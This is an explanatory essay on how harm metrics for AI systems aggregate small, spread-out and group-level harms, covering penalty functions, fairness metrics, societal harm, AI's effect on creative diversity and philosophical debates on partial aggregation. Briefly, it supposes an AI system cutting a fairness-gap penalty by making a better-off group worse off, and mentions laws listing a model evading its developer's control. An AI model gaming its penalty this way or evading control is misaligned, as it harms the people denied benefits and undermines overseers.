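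Other social harms are harder to trace to single acts. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, gives the example of gentrification. No single affluent newcomer prices the older residents out of a neighbourhood, and there may be no particular number of newcomers at which the damage begins. Kahn concludes that people's main duty is to help set up institutions that can prevent such outcomes. A penalty on each newcomer's decision would be hard to calculate, but a city can count the residents who have had to leave, and it can do so without settling the dispute between Nefsky and Chappell.

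### When a thinly spread harm vanishes

Once the individual losses are known, it is possible to work out exactly which rules will miss them. Suppose that an action causes a total harm H and spreads it equally over n people, so that each loses H/n. A per-person penalty applies some function f to each loss and adds up the results:

penalty = n × f(H/n)

If f leaves each loss as it is, the penalty is n × H/n = H, however many people share the harm. If f squares each loss, the penalty is n × (H/n)² = H²/n, which halves whenever the number of people doubles. If f counts only the part of each loss above a cut-off c, the penalty is H − nc as long as each loss exceeds c, and zero when n is H/c or more.

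A square root has the opposite effect. The penalty becomes n × √(H/n) = √(nH), which rises as the harm spreads. The square root is concave, so each extra pound one person loses adds less to the penalty than the one before. The table applies all four rules to a total loss of 200,000 pounds. Its first and third rows are cases B and A of the payment system.

| People sharing the loss | Loss per person (pounds) | Sum | Sum above a cut-off of 5 pounds | Sum of squares | Sum of square roots |
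|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 199,900 | 2,000,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 195,000 | 40,000,000 | 14,142 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 200,000 | 0 | 400,000 | 141,421 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 200,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 447,214 |

The cut-off counts no harm when 40,000 or more people share it. Squaring the losses never gives a total of zero, but it makes case A look 5,000 times less serious than case B. Taking square roots makes case A look about 70 times more serious. Few designers would choose a square root, but they might well cap each person's loss to stop extreme values from dominating the total, and a cap is also concave. With a cap of 100 pounds a head, case A scores 200,000 and case B scores only 2,000.

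When harm is spread very thinly, the share that the penalty counts depends on the slope of f at zero. If f(0) is zero, then for tiny losses f(h) is roughly that slope multiplied by h, so the total penalty approaches the slope multiplied by H. A plain sum has a slope of 1 and counts all the harm. Squares and cut-offs are flat at zero, so they eventually lose all of it as the harm is spread more thinly. A designer can avoid this by adding a square to the loss instead of replacing the loss with a square. With f(h) = h + h²/1,000, case A scores 200,400 and case B scores 2,200,000. This function penalises concentrated harm heavily and still never counts less than the full total. Anyone who thinks many tiny losses should never outweigh one grave loss will want a different rule.

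Averaging shrinks a harm in another way. If k people in a population of N each lose L, the mean loss across the population is (k/N) × L, and in case B the fraction k/N is 0.00002. Some penalties proposed for AI systems also use averages, but over states or goals rather than people.

A designer can undo the division by multiplying the weight λ by N, but N may change later. If a company doubles its number of users without changing λ, the same 20 ruined customers count half as much.

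### Institutions that add, and some that refuse

Public health has added small risks across populations for decades. In papers from 1981 and 1985, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described what he called the prevention paradox. A large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. If 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of falling ill, about 100 of them will. If a million others each have a 0.1% chance, about 1,000 will. A programme that ignored everyone with a risk below 1% would miss ten of every eleven cases.

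One of Rose's examples was Down's syndrome, which is much more likely when the mother is older. Women under 30 had the lowest individual risk but about half of the affected babies, because so many of them gave birth. Women aged 40 and over had only about 13%. The paradox is that a measure that helps the population a great deal may offer very little to each person, so people have little reason of their own to take part.

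In Rose's argument, each person's risk is small, but those who fall ill may suffer severely, so accepting it doesn't require adding up trivial harms. Someone who refuses to let many headaches outweigh a death can still agree that preventing 1,000 heart attacks is better than preventing 100. The argument is an objection to any metric that calculates each person's expected harm and then discards the small values, because such a metric treats a serious disease as negligible just because nobody knows in advance who will get it.

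Under a 1980 Federal Trade Commission footnote, a small harm to a large number of people can count as a substantial injury. The pest-control company Orkin had sold contracts with fixed annual renewal fees and then raised the fees for about 207,000 customers. The increases brought in more than $7 million over four years, or roughly $34 per customer. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the Commission's finding that this was a substantial injury, although each customer's annual loss was small. The Commission must also show that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided the injury and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it, so the Commission can't prohibit every practice that does a little harm to many people.

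Radiation protection specialists use addition more cautiously. They calculate a collective dose by adding the doses everyone in a population receives. Shrader-Frechette cites an estimate from the 1970s that one rad, an older unit of radiation dose, causes about 0.0002 cancers. If risk is strictly proportional to dose, giving 10 rads to each of 1,000 people causes about two cancers, and so does giving a thousandth of a rad to each of 10 million. For most common types of radiation, a thousandth of a rad is about what a person receives from natural sources in a day or two.

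The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which most national regulators follow, warned in its 2007 recommendations against using collective dose to predict cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. Such predictions are biologically and statistically very uncertain. The Commission does consider collective dose useful for comparing protective measures, for example at a nuclear plant. It also wants anyone who reports a collective dose to state the range of individual doses and the period covered, so that readers can see what went into the sum.

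The difficulty is again the slope at zero, but here it is a fact about biology. The 10 million tiny doses cause two cancers if risk is proportional to dose all the way down, and none if they fall below a threshold under which radiation does no damage. Researchers can't easily tell which is true, because two extra cancers would be hard to detect among the millions that those people will develop anyway. The warning is therefore a reason to distrust a precise total, but it doesn't prove that the total is zero. It has much less force against adding up overcharges, since a company's accounts show exactly how much each customer paid.

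Recent laws on advanced AI restrict which harms count toward the total. California's SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it closer to California's law, also limits its definition to a single incident.

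These limits suit laws about catastrophes, because an investigator can establish when an incident happened and which model was involved. They also exclude most harm that is spread thinly across many people, however large the total. Suppose an AI billing assistant overcharges 100 million people by $2 a month. The overcharges cost them $2.4 billion in a year, more than twice SB 53's billion-dollar threshold, but there is no single incident of the kind either law describes. The Federal Trade Commission could treat the same overcharges as a substantial injury.

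## The case for comparing groups

A total can include every small harm without showing who suffered it. Beckers and colleagues describe two policies that each leave 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 worse off by 1 unit and harm nobody else. The victims of one policy are effectively a random selection, while the victims of the other all come from one identifiable population, such as poor African Americans. Beckers and colleagues expect people to feel quite differently about the two policies, although the number of victims and the harm to each are the same.

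### What an unlabelled list leaves out

Anonymity, the property that swapping people's harms leaves a metric's value unchanged, means in symbols that for every reordering π of the N people,

H(h1, …, hN) = H(hπ(1), …, hπ(N))

A two-line proof shows that every anonymous metric gives the two policies the same value:

1. Each policy produces a list of 1,000 ones and 99,000 zeros, so reordering one list gives the other.
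2. An anonymous metric has the same value for a list and for any reordering of it, so it has the same value for both policies.

The proof works however the metric combines the harms. The sum is 1,000 under both policies, and the maximum is 1. Inequality-averse rules, which penalise uneven distributions, also fail to distinguish the policies. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, is 0.99 for both lists. It reflects that 1% of people bear all the harm, but it would be the same whether or not those people were neighbours.

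The proof applies to harms that have already happened. Before a genuine lottery, everyone has an expected harm of 0.01, whereas a policy aimed at 1,000 known people gives each of them an expected harm of 1. The two lists of expected harms are not reorderings of each other, and their sums of squares are 10 and 1,000. But the difference depends only on how predictable the victims are, so a policy aimed at 1,000 known people scattered across the country would also score 1,000.

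Anonymity is appealing because it counts one person's loss as much as anyone else's, so giving it up requires a reason. One possible reason is that a baseline set at a poor community's present condition ignores any harms the community suffered earlier. Another is that people usually turn to neighbours and relatives for help, which is harder when those people are victims too.

A metric can use group labels without favouring any particular group. Suppose the poor community has 10,000 members, and a designer measures the highest average harm in any listed group. Under the random policy, about 100 of the victims belong to the community, so its average harm is about 0.01, the same as everyone else's. Under the other policy, its average is 0.1 and everyone else's is zero. The metric would give the same results if the community were rich instead of poor.

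Comparing groups requires a list of groups, which Beckers and colleagues want drawn up in advance. They don't limit it to groups defined by sex or ethnicity, since a new freeway might do most of its damage to one racially integrated, middle-class neighbourhood. The choice of groups matters because the same harms can look evenly spread under one grouping and concentrated under another.

### Comparing averages between groups

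The simplest way to use group labels is to report a system's results separately for each group, which is called disaggregated evaluation. A parity metric reduces those results to a comparison of averages. Such metrics are popular among computer scientists. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures that researchers had proposed for checking AI systems against ethical principles, mostly in articles from 2017 to 2023. Of these, 367 concerned fairness.

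Suppose a lender uses an AI system to decide on loans. Let G be an applicant's group, let Ŷ = 1 mean that the lender approves the loan, and let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay it. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Exact equality is rare in practice, so people often use a looser test. The four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for judging hiring procedures, compares the selection rate of a disadvantaged group with that of the most advantaged group. If b is the disadvantaged group, the rule requires that

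Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b) / Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) ≥ 0.8

Equalised odds takes account of who would repay. It requires equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The following invented figures show how these tests can disagree.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
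| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 300 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 480 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Applicants who would default | 400 | 700 |
| Approved, of those who would default | 40 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| All approved | 520 (52%) | 310 (31%) |

The lender satisfies equalised odds, because both percentages match. It fails demographic parity by 21 percentage points. It also fails the four-fifths rule, since 31% divided by 52% is about 0.6.

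A defender of equalised odds can say that neither group has grounds for complaint, because the lender makes mistakes at the same rate in both. A defender of demographic parity can answer that fewer people in group b are able to repay because employers have underpaid them for decades, and that anyone who relies on equalised odds takes this injustice as given. Their disagreement is much like a dispute about the baseline, and they cannot settle it by arithmetic.

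Approval is also an imperfect measure of benefit. To reach demographic parity by lending more to group b, the lender would have to approve another 210 people. Only 60 of the people it rejected in that group would repay, so at least 150 of the new loans would end in default, which can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal. The problem extends beyond lending. In their whole collection, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a measurement of one part of a system, such as the model, to a harm that users experienced.

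### Equal harm and levelling down

Parity metrics compare groups only with each other, so they miss any harm that falls equally on all of them. In case A of the payment system, the members of one group lost 2 pounds each and nobody else lost anything. If the system instead took 2 pounds from all 1,000,000 people, the total loss would rise from 200,000 to 2,000,000 pounds, but the gap between the group and everyone else would fall from 2 pounds to zero. A lender that rejects every applicant satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, and a lender that decides by tossing a coin satisfies both on average.

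A lender can also close a gap by treating the better-off group worse. In the example above, it could pass the four-fifths rule by cutting approvals in group a from 520 to 387, since 310 divided by 387 is just over 0.8. That would deny loans to 133 people in group a without giving one to anybody in group b. Even if the lender first rejected the 40 borrowers who would default, 93 people who would have repaid would lose their loans. Cutting approvals to 310 would achieve perfect demographic parity and deny loans to 210 people.

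Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to the view that equality is valuable in itself. Defenders of equality usually reply that a gap can be bad in one respect without being the only thing that matters, so they can condemn the lender too. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help if a designer penalises an AI system only for the gap. The system can then reduce the penalty just as well by lowering one group as by raising the other, and lowering is often easier.

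The danger is smaller when people compete for a fixed number of places. An employer with ten vacancies who hires fewer people from one group must hire more from another, so closing the gap at least benefits somebody.

One remedy is to penalise the average harm in the worst-off group instead of the gap between groups. Harming a better-off group can never lower that average. But this average doesn't include harm to other groups as long as they remain better off, so the designer still needs to include total harm in the metric.

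### Harm to society at large

The metrics discussed so far all sort individual outcomes by group, so they can miss what Smuha calls societal harm, which goes beyond the sum of the members' losses. For example, people may consent to a company profiling them, but if a political campaign uses the profiles to manipulate voters, the distorted election affects everyone, including people who shared no data. Smuha also considers officials who rely on AI systems they cannot properly check when they decide on benefits or investigate tax fraud. A wrong decision harms the person it concerns. On Smuha's account, the loss of accountability also weakens the rule of law, which matters even to people who never go to court.

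Individual complaints are a poor way to discover damage to groups. Each person's loss may be too small to justify the cost of a legal challenge, which Smuha calls the "threshold problem". The damage may also appear only after years of repeated use, when it is hard to show which system caused it.

European law already refers to harms of this kind. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes negative effects on "the society as a whole". It also cites research suggesting that AI-generated fake content could reduce general trust without directly harming any one person.

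Individual harm is often hard to separate from societal harm. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes Bill Baine, an American who went without unemployment benefits for months after the identification service ID.me failed to recognise his face. The number of people receiving benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after the service was introduced. Some of the people who stopped receiving them were presumably fraudsters, but nobody knows how many had genuine claims. Thomas and Bartolo count the public's hours on hold and loss of trust in public services as societal harms. The hours on hold are individual losses that somebody could add up. The loss of trust is harder to assign to particular people, because it can affect those who have never claimed benefits.

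Thomas and Bartolo argue that fairness metrics tend to aggregate individual impacts and miss longer-term effects on society. Rismani and colleagues' collection of measures supports them. Its 205 measures related to harm to social systems deal with how well people understand an AI system, or how much energy it uses and carbon it emits, and none covers cultural, socio-economic or political harm.

### Better stories, less variety

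Researchers have measured in some detail how AI affects the variety of creative work. This is a group-level effect because variety here is a property of a collection of works, so examining a single story cannot show that it has fallen.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was) than unaided stories. The least creative writers gained most.

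To measure variety, Doshi and Hauser used a language model to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its content. They calculated how similar each story was to the average of the others written under the same conditions. Among unaided writers, the similarity scores spanned 8.1 points on a 100-point scale. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 10.7% of that span, and access to five raised it by 8.9%. Both increases were less than one point, but they occurred while the individual stories were improving. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the writers together produce a narrower range of stories.

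Later evidence mostly points the same way. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier experiments and found that AI help raised people's creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of their ideas by 0.86. The estimated drop in diversity comes from only six experiments in four studies, including Doshi and Hauser's, and shrinks to about 0.66 without the most extreme result.

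The pattern extends beyond short stories. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved individual play but led players towards similar openings. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which human-written essays added about two to eight times more to collective diversity than essays by GPT-4. Measuring variety within each person's work can miss a loss of variety across the group. *Echoes in AI* (2025) cites research in which each person's ideas were as diverse with AI as without it, but the group's ideas were less diverse.

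Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) found an even sharper contrast in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, in which 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone and then another with ChatGPT. When the AI led and the student only approved or rejected its output, individual stories combined an average of 4.07 genres, compared with 3.45 for unaided stories. But the stories also became more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.647 to 0.779, where 1 means identical. Similarity was 0.710 when students devised the idea and outline and left the drafting to the AI.

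Every student wrote the unaided story first, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the change from one story to the next. The comparison between ways of using AI is more reliable because Hosanagar and Ahn assigned them at random. They used GPT-3.5, an old model. The AI-led stories were less varied than the unaided ones but no better, and readers found them slightly less interesting.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, explain why the loss may be hard to notice at first. They define diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random from the pool. If a fraction x of people use the AI, then

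diversity = (1 − x)² × D(human) + x² × D(AI) + 2x(1 − x) × D(mixed)

Here D(human) is the average difference between two unaided works, D(AI) is the difference between two AI-assisted works, and D(mixed) is the difference between an unaided work and an AI-assisted one. Average quality is simpler, because it changes by the same amount with each new user.

In an extreme case, everyone who uses the AI submits the same story, and all other pairs of stories are completely different. D(AI) is then 0, the other two values are 1, and the formula reduces to 1 − x². Diversity falls only from 1 to 0.99 when the share of users rises from zero to 10%, but from 0.75 to 0.64 when the share rises from 50% to 60%. The first writer to use the AI does almost no damage to the pool, and later users do more because their stories duplicate more of the existing ones.

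Nguyen and colleagues also tested people who could choose whether to accept AI help. Participants had to suggest creative explanations for odd events, such as stars vanishing one by one from the night sky. The table gives the results for each kind of help offered, including the work of people who declined it. A value of 1 equals the result for a separate group who worked without AI.

| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time taken |
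|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas only | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Copying made the average answer 24% better but the set of answers 16% less diverse. When the AI supplied only ideas, diversity rose slightly and quality fell slightly, so AI help does not always make individual work better and the set less varied.

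Other experiments support this qualification. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by offering writers plots from ten different AI personas, which reduced the convergence. Nguyen and colleagues also preserved more diversity in most settings by using several models and personas. AI's effect on diversity may also change over time. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), stories evolved over repeated rounds in networks of people, AI systems or both. The AI-only networks began with the most diverse stories but lost diversity, while the mixed networks gained it and finished with the most.

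### Whether someone always bears the loss

People who believe that only individuals can be harmed would attribute the harm in these examples to individuals. If a narrower range of stories is harmful, it harms the readers who would have enjoyed the missing ones. If scientists all pursue similar hypotheses, some patients may wait longer for a cure. Even Smuha describes the interest in an equal society as one that individuals share, so a metric could record a loss for each of them. Societal harm would then be a small harm to each of very many people, and a simple sum of individual harms would count it.

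This reply is strong in principle. Under it, anyone who alleges a societal harm must explain who loses and how. That is a useful safeguard, since Thomas and Bartolo acknowledge the concern that governments could invoke the societal harm of disinformation to silence dissent. The reply also guards against double counting. A designer who subtracts both the fall in diversity and the readers' losses from an AI system's objective penalises the same damage twice.

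Nobody can list the readers who missed out on a story that was never written. The loss also depends on which action the designer evaluates, because helping one more writer may barely change the pool of stories, while offering the same assistant to every writer may change it a lot. A company that evaluates each conversation separately could therefore miss most of the damage, even if it knew exactly what readers value.

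Smuha's proposals suggest a way around this difficulty. European environmental law provides for public environmental monitoring and lets people challenge some decisions without proving personal harm. Smuha recommends similar arrangements for AI, and notes that existing indices break down even an abstract interest such as the rule of law into elements that people can assess. Similarly, a company could track the diversity of what its users produce as a warning sign, even if diversity matters only for its value to individuals.

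The reply also limits what the proof about anonymous metrics shows. The proof assumes that the two policies cause the same harms, but a policy that targets a poor community may also frighten the 9,000 members it does not directly harm. If each of them loses 0.05 units, the total harm rises from 1,000 to 1,450 units, and even a plain sum favours the random policy. Anyone who would still object to the targeting without these extra losses must believe that the distribution of harm between groups matters in itself. Only that belief requires a metric with group labels, because an anonymous metric can account for the extra losses if it counts fear as a harm.

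## Whether trivial harms can add up to a serious one

If damage to society consists of small losses to very many people, a simple sum will count it, but someone still has to decide how that sum compares with a grave loss to a few. Philosophers usually approach this question through an extreme case in which a rescuer can either save one person from death or cure any number of strangers' mild headaches. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, compares this with a choice between preventing one death and preventing many cases of paralysis. Many people would let one person die to save enough others from paralysis, but would not let anyone die to cure any number of headaches.

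### Full, no and partial aggregation

Under full aggregation, every harm has some weight, so enough headaches are worse than a death. Norcross (1997) defends this in *Comparing Harms* with a chain of comparisons. Some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death. Some larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive (A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C), then some vast number of headaches is worse than one death.

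Anyone who wants to break the chain must name a harm so bad that one case of it is worse than any number of cases of the next harm down. Death is the obvious candidate, but Norcross doubts that anyone could seriously think one death worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He also thinks it is sometimes right to raise a speed limit for the convenience of many, although a few people will die as a result.

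On the no-aggregation view, which never adds up harms to different people, rescuers must always help whoever faces the worst harm, as in the pure form of Scanlon's comparison of complaints. No number of headaches can then outweigh a death. But rescuers must also save one person from breaking both legs rather than a million people from each breaking their left leg. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, gives this as a reason to think the view goes too far.

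The best-known version of partial aggregation, under which smaller harms count against a larger one only if they are serious enough relative to it, comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, and has the name Aggregate Relevant Claims. As Tomlin sets it out, a rescuer takes five steps:

1. List everyone whose welfare is at stake. Each of them has a claim to help.
2. Find the claims that compete, meaning those that the rescuer cannot satisfy together.
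3. Give each claim a strength, which is greater the more the person would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it.
4. Compare each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it, and discard it as irrelevant if it is too weak by comparison.
5. Add up the strengths of the remaining claims and choose the option that satisfies the largest total.

Suppose, for illustration, that a claim against death has a strength of 100, one against paralysis 40, one against losing a finger 12 and one against a headache 0.001. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as its strongest competitor. The table shows what happens when various groups compete with one dying person.

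| Competing group | Plain sum | Relevant to a death? | Sum that counts | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people facing paralysis | 80 | Yes | 80 | The dying person |
| 3 people facing paralysis | 120 | Yes | 120 | The three |
| 100 people facing the loss of a finger | 1,200 | No | 0 | The dying person |
| 1 billion people with headaches | 1,000,000 | No | 0 | The dying person |

Rather than use a fixed fraction like a quarter, Voorhoeve asks, by Steuwer's account, whether people could permissibly put their own claim first. Nobody has to accept paralysis to save a stranger's life, so claims against paralysis are relevant to a death, while claims against headaches are not. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) similarly asks whether one could sympathise with someone who wanted to put their own claim first. Either test gives a reason for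 drawing a line, although reasonable people will disagree about which side a lost finger falls on.

Under the procedure, many of the steps in Norcross's chain hold, but the conclusion does not. In the figures above, 100 people who would each lose a finger outweigh ten facing paralysis (1,200 against 400), and those ten outweigh one dying person, but the dying person outweighs the 100. A rescuer who can reach only one group should therefore save the 100 if the dying person is absent. If the dying person is present, the fingers become irrelevant and the rescuer should save the ten, so, oddly, the dying person's presence changes who gets help even though that person gets none.

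Defenders reply that letting someone die would be disrespectful if done to save other people's fingers, but not if done to save ten people from paralysis. Tomlin finds such replies convincing. Privitera's *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (2017) argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with the cycle fails.

### A million small decisions

Parfit's *Justifiability to Each Person* (2003) uses a repeated choice to argue against the idea that some harms are too trivial to count. Suppose that each member of a community of a million people faces a year of pain, and someone can spare any one of them that year by giving everybody else one minute of the same pain. If a minute is too trivial to weigh against a year, this is the right decision for each member. After a million such decisions, everyone has avoided one year of pain but suffered 999,999 separate minutes of it, or about 1.9 years.

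Whether the policy helps depends on the size of the community. Among 100,000 people, the same policy would replace a year of pain with about 69 days, and everyone would gain. It makes everyone worse off when each decision affects more than 525,600 other people, which is also when the minutes imposed by a single decision add up to more than a year. So when the same people take turns being spared and bearing the harm, looking at each person's total gives the same answer as adding harms across people.

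Parfit's argument depends on the same people bearing the burdens repeatedly. If every decision burdened a different million people, a million decisions would impose one minute of pain on each of a trillion people and spare a million others a year each. Total pain would still go up, because a trillion minutes is about 1.9 million years and only a million years would be spared. But nobody would suffer more than a minute, so someone who opposes aggregation could accept the whole series. The argument therefore refutes a threshold that ignores small harms in each decision separately, but not a threshold applied to each person's total.

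Someone who adds up harms may answer that the first decision has the same effects whether or not others follow it, so if it is wrong as part of the series, it is wrong on its own. Defenders of partial aggregation can deny that a verdict on a series applies to each choice in it. Wu (2021) does so in *Aggregation and Reductio*, which responds to a related argument by the philosopher Joe Horton by rejecting the principles that connect single choices with choices over time. Tomlin suggests applying the relevance test to a whole policy or sequence of decisions, since a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be relevant to a death even if no single ailment is.

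A cut-off in a harm metric needs similar treatment, as the Harmless Torturers case showed. If a system ignores the first five minutes of pain that each decision causes a person, it will score all million of Parfit's decisions as zero. If it instead applies the cut-off to each person's running total, it will start counting at the sixth minute. The total also has to include pain caused by other systems that affect the same people. Otherwise, a thousand systems could each give someone five minutes of pain and report no harm, although that person would have suffered for about three and a half days.

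### Headaches and small risks of death

Many people who would never let someone die to cure headaches will drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller, which carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses this to argue that most people are already committed to letting headaches outweigh a death. The argument compares three events:

- One person dies prematurely.
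- Five million people each have a moderate headache for a day.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Most people think that one person's death is worse than five million people's headaches. Norcross argues that exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death is worse than the one death, because it would be better to direct a cloud of poisonous gas at one person, who would die, than to expose five million people to it at those odds. About five of them would probably die, and the chance that nobody would die is less than 1%. But the headaches seem worse than the risks, since it seems better for five million people to drive to the pharmacy, each with a one-in-a-million risk of dying on the way, than to endure their headaches. These three judgments form a cycle, and Norcross would break it by rejecting the judgment that the death is worse than the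 headaches.

Beckers and colleagues reply that there is no real cycle, because people weight the same probability differently in the two stories. If w(p) is the weight they give to a probability p, then

weighted expected harm = the sum of w(p) × harm over the possible outcomes

If a death again counts as 100, five million one-in-a-million risks have an unweighted expected harm of 500. People know driving from daily experience and treat its risk as practically zero. If w is zero, the weighted harm of five million drives is also zero, and the headaches are worse than the drives. Poisonous gas is unfamiliar and frightening, and if people inflate its risk tenfold, the weighted harm is 5,000, far more than the 100 for one death. On this account, "five million small risks" refers to something different in each story.

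This plausibly explains why people hold all three opinions, but it is a weak defence of them. About five people die in either story, whatever the survivors feel about driving. Beckers and colleagues themselves cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who observed that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that this significantly increased the number of deaths. A designer who uses the true probabilities in both stories has to treat the risks as equivalent to five deaths. Anyone who still thinks the headaches are worse than the risks must think that five million headaches are worse than five deaths, and so worse than one.

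Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, reaches a similar conflict without assuming that "worse than" is transitive, or that outcomes are better or worse at all. Someone has swallowed a poison that causes a headache and then death. One antidote is certain to save the victim's life but leaves the headache. Another has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing, and otherwise saves the victim's life and cures the headache. It seems permissible to bring the riskier antidote, and to do the same for each later victim. In a long enough series, about one victim in every billion will almost certainly die while the others are spared a headache. If it is wrong to let one person die to cure 999,999,999 headaches, it seems wrong to make that result nearly certain.

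Each of these victims faces the risk only once, unlike the people in Parfit's example, so keeping a running total for each person does not resolve the conflict. Dougherty does not say which judgment to give up. A defender of the riskier antidote can say that it gives every victim better prospects, but this argument brings aggregation back in the way Fried described, because it allows headaches to outweigh a death when nobody knows who will die.

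### Groups that face a mixture of harms

In the rescue cases so far, everyone in a group has been at risk of the same harm. Real policies affect people in different ways, and Tomlin shows that the fourth step of Aggregate Relevant Claims is ambiguous when harms within a group differ. A rescuer could compare each claim with the strongest claim in the opposing group, or with the strongest claim in either group.

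Suppose the rescuer decides whether a claim counts by comparing it only with the claims of the opposing group. If the choice is between one dying person (a claim of 100) and three people facing paralysis (40 each, 120 in total), the rescuer should save the three. Now two people who would each lose a finger (12 each) join the dying person, and a billion such people join the three. The two added claims count because they compete with paralysis, while the billion don't because they compete with a death. The totals are now 124 and 120, so the rescuer should switch to the dying person's group, even though the other group gained a billion people. Tomlin objects that claims of equal strength deserve equal weight.

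A related problem arises if the rescuer uses the strongest claim in either group to decide which harms count. Suppose a lifeboat is on its way to save 20 people from losing a finger (a total harm of 240) rather than three people from paralysis (120). The crew then learn that someone among the 20 is dying. Lost fingers no longer count when compared with a death, so the total falls to 100 for the 20 and stays at 120 for the three. The crew must now turn the boat around, because the rule makes the larger group less worth saving when one of its members is dying.

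Tomlin also doubts that the procedure applies to most health budgets. A hospital with $1 million could pay for two life-saving operations at $500,000 each, or for a billion headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital can afford to treat any two patients, so no two claims compete. A conflict arises only among three or more patients, such as two who need operations and one with a headache, and step 2 does not cover such conflicts.

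Steuwer's repair extends the idea of matching equal claims against each other. Rescuers start with the strongest claim and offset it with claims from the other side, then move on to weaker ones. A claim can offset another only if it is relevant to that claim. A person with a strong claim can also veto counting claims too trivial to be relevant to theirs, if counting them would prevent that person's rescue.

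In the lifeboat case, the three people facing paralysis together outweigh the dying person, but the 20 finger injuries are relevant to paralysis and tip the balance back in the dying person's favor. The dying person therefore has no reason to veto counting them, and the boat keeps its course. When a billion people join one side and two join the other, all of their claims count or none do, and the side with the three people facing paralysis wins either way.

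Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) raises two further problems, which Hart examines in detail in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Suppose a rescuer should save one dying person rather than save 1,000 people from losing a finger. A hundred people facing paralysis then join the dying person's side, and only three join the other. Under some versions of partial aggregation, the three offset the dying person and the 1,000 fingers outweigh the hundred cases of paralysis, so the rescuer should switch sides. Hart calls this kind of result devastating but avoidable. Steuwer's veto blocks it here, although Hart thinks Steuwer's view still faces a version of the problem.

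Horton's other problem affects every form of partial aggregation. Four hospital wards illustrate it. Ward A has one dying patient, ward B has three patients facing paralysis, ward C has five facing paralysis, and ward D has 20 facing the loss of a finger. The table applies the figures above to different pairs of wards.

| Choice | Strengths that count | Ward to treat |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 100 against 120 | B |
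| C or D | 200 against 240 | D |
| A or D | 100 against 0 | A |
| C or B | 200 against 120 | C |

Suppose the hospital must treat either A and C together or B and D together. The first two rows favour B and D, but the last two favour A and C. Either choice reverses a pair of decisions the hospital would have made separately. This cannot happen with a plain sum, because two larger totals always add up to more than two smaller ones.

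Steuwer and Hart both accept the result and argue that it is tolerable, because people's claims affect one another. Hart compares this to football, where a team can lose even though each of its players is better than the corresponding opponent. This is a fair defence of the moral theory, but the result is still awkward for an organisation, because two departments could each follow the rule correctly and together do something that head office would forbid under the same rule.

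### When the serious harm is only a risk

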